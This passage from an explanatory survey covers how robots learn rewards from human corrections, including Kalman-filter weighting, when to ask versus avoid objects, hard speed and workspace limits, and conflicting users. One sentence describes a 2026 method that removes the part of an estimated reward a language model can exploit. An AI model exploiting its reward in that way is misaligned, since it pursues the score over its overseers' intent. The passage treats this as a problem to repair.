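| 10% | 16.0% success | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% | 2.3% success | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

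Combining the two also sped up learning when five volunteers compared motions in a simulated window-opening task, though the screen showed a score for each motion as a rough guide, which may have influenced their answers. In another test, simulated people made the comparisons, and the policies were trained in simulation and then run on a real arm. After 600,000 training steps, policies trained with the combination picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of attempts, while policies trained from comparisons alone never succeeded.

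Cao and colleagues keep the correction at each step between −1 and 1. This limits the damage from a wrong answer, but it also limits how strongly people can penalize a rare disaster. Their method did poorly on Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' problems even with many answers, because all the trajectories it compared came from the faulty reward's policy. If both trajectories show a car blocking an on-ramp, for example, a person can't easily teach it to merge by choosing between them.

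*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses corrections to learn when a robot should adjust its motion and in which directions, then uses the task reward to choose the adjustment. On three tasks with a tray, a marker and a cup, this method succeeded in 27 of 36 attempts, compared with 11 of 36 for a robot that copied the corrections. This division fits the evidence that people often step in at the right moment but correct the motion badly. The method doesn't recover preferences missing from the task reward, because that reward still determines which adjustment is best.

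In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model rewrites the reward after each short training run, using the success rate and a diagnosis of what went wrong. People don't have to answer questions, but someone must first define success. To repair a language model itself, *IR³* (2026) splits an estimated reward into a sound part and a part that the model can exploit, then retrains the model with the exploitable part removed, penalised or capped.

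### Acting before the doubt is gone

A robot usually has to act before it has enough evidence to settle on one reward. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) give the mug arm a way to record how sure it is of each weight. They replace the learning rate α with a matrix K:

θ_new = θ_old + K × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

K is the gain of a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. It is large for weights the robot is unsure of and shrinks as corrections accumulate. Suppose the robot is learning one weight, its initial variance and the noise variance of each correction are both 1, and the person's wishes never change. The gain is then 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth, so a clumsy tenth push does much less harm than it would under a fixed learning rate. If the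 engineer allows for wishes that drift, the gain levels off above zero.

In one example, a person pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both. With the filter, the robot can be confident about the laptop and still unsure about the table. While the person is available, it can choose a starting position or arrange a virtual scene so that the next correction will reduce its uncertainty the most. Once corrections stop, it can avoid the table altogether. In simulations, using uncertainty made learning faster. But the filter assumes that people aim for the best path and miss at random, so it will misjudge someone who deliberately makes only a small improvement.

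Whether the robot should avoid an object or ask the person about it depends on the penalty for each. In the three-hypothesis example, suppose the robot loses 1 point in travel time by going around an object and 10 points by passing over something the person cares about.

| What the arm does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Takes the direct path | 9.1 |
| Avoids only the cup | 6.7 |
| Avoids only the laptop | 4.4 |
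| Avoids both | 2.0 |
| Asks, then avoids only what matters | 0.9, plus the cost of asking |

For a single trip, the arm should ask only if the penalty for interrupting the person is less than about 1.1 points. But over 100 trips, avoiding both objects would lose about 109 points, and one answer could prevent nearly all of that loss. A household robot should therefore ask more readily than one that won't return to the desk. If it has to act within a second, it can avoid both objects now and ask later.

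How much the robot learns also depends on which question it asks. To find out whether a person cares about the laptop or the cup, the arm should show one path that passes over the laptop and another that passes over the cup. If it showed a path that avoids both objects and one that avoids neither, people who care about the laptop and people who care about the cup would give the same answer. Mehta and Losey apply this principle by choosing pairs of motions for which their neural networks confidently predict different answers. Across 500 simulated people, this worked significantly better than choosing questions at random.

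### Limits that learning can't change

Some mistakes are too serious to leave to a learned reward. Pushes can gradually wear away a penalty that nobody meant to change, as with the arm's penalty on length, and a penalty for moving fast near people could go the same way. An engineer can prevent this by taking the rule out of the reward and making it a condition on planning:

maximise R(ξ; θ), subject to speed(ξ) ≤ v_max and ξ staying inside the permitted area

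The robot can choose only among paths that meet the conditions, whatever it learns about θ. Mehta and Losey recommend such limits on speed and workspace, and acknowledge that they can't guarantee their robot will learn safe behaviour without them.

A fixed limit takes no effort from the user and doesn't require the robot to stop and ask questions, but it can reduce performance on every trip. A speed limit that lengthens a 6-second trip to 9 seconds does so even when the room is empty. A limit that depends on how close people are would avoid that loss, but only if the robot can detect them reliably. The engineer can also forget to include a limit as easily as a term in the reward. Fixed limits are therefore best for a few dangers that are severe, easy to measure and the same for everyone.

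### When sources or people disagree

When the written reward and the corrections conflict, Bayes' rule weighs each by the strength of its evidence. Suppose the engineer's reward makes the robot 99% sure that neither object matters, and each push is eight times as likely if one of them does. The probability that something matters is then 7% after one push, 39% after two and 84% after three. Trusting the engineer this much keeps the robot from overreacting to an accidental bump, but a person with a good reason has to push three times before the robot concludes that an object probably matters. If the conflict continues, the robot may be missing a feature, or the pushes may come from different people.

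Pooling different people's corrections can erase what the robot has learned. Suppose one resident pushes the arm away from the laptop five times, and another, who wants shorter trips, pushes it back five times. The robot assumes that each correction from someone who cares about the laptop has an 80% chance of being a push away and a 20% chance of being a push back, and that these chances are reversed for someone who doesn't care. If the robot keeps one belief for both residents, the ten pushes cancel exactly. With a separate belief for each, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the first resident cares about the laptop, and the same that the second doesn't.

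Keeping separate beliefs about what each person wants doesn't settle whom the robot should follow when both are present. The robot can't simply add up their rewards, because a resident who pushes consistently might care a great deal or might just be careful. Somebody has to decide who takes priority, for instance by letting the laptop's owner overrule other people near the laptop. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of people is wrong, adapting to them can leave it with a worse reward than a designer could write by hand, which is a good reason to keep the original written reward for comparison.

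### How far should a correction spread?

A person's push could change one movement, all of the robot's future trips for that person, or the behaviour of every robot the company has sold. The right scope depends on why the person pushed. If someone keeps the mug low because they dislike having it near their face, the robot should remember that preference without assuming their neighbours share it. If the arm spills coffee whenever it turns sharply, the problem probably affects everyone who has the same model. A single push is rarely enough to tell these cases apart, but the robot can quickly ask whether the correction applies only this time or always.

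Additive repair offers a convenient way to keep these scopes apart. The robot could use

R = R_written + g_shared + g_personal

so that a correction goes into the personal term first and an engineer moves it to the shared term only when people in several homes have made the same one. If a user moves out, the operator can delete their term without touching the rest.

Agreement between homes is useful evidence that a correction is right, but not proof. Even at the 30% rate of harmful takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, three independent corrections would all be harmful only 2.7% of the time. But people who use the same awkward controls or share a false belief about the robot will tend to make the same mistake.

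A repaired reward also needs testing before other robots use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could reliably train new policies on their repaired rewards. Longer training did no harm on the traffic and pandemic problems, but on the insulin problem it eventually made performance worse. The test should therefore include training for longer than usual and checking the policy's behaviour as well as its score.
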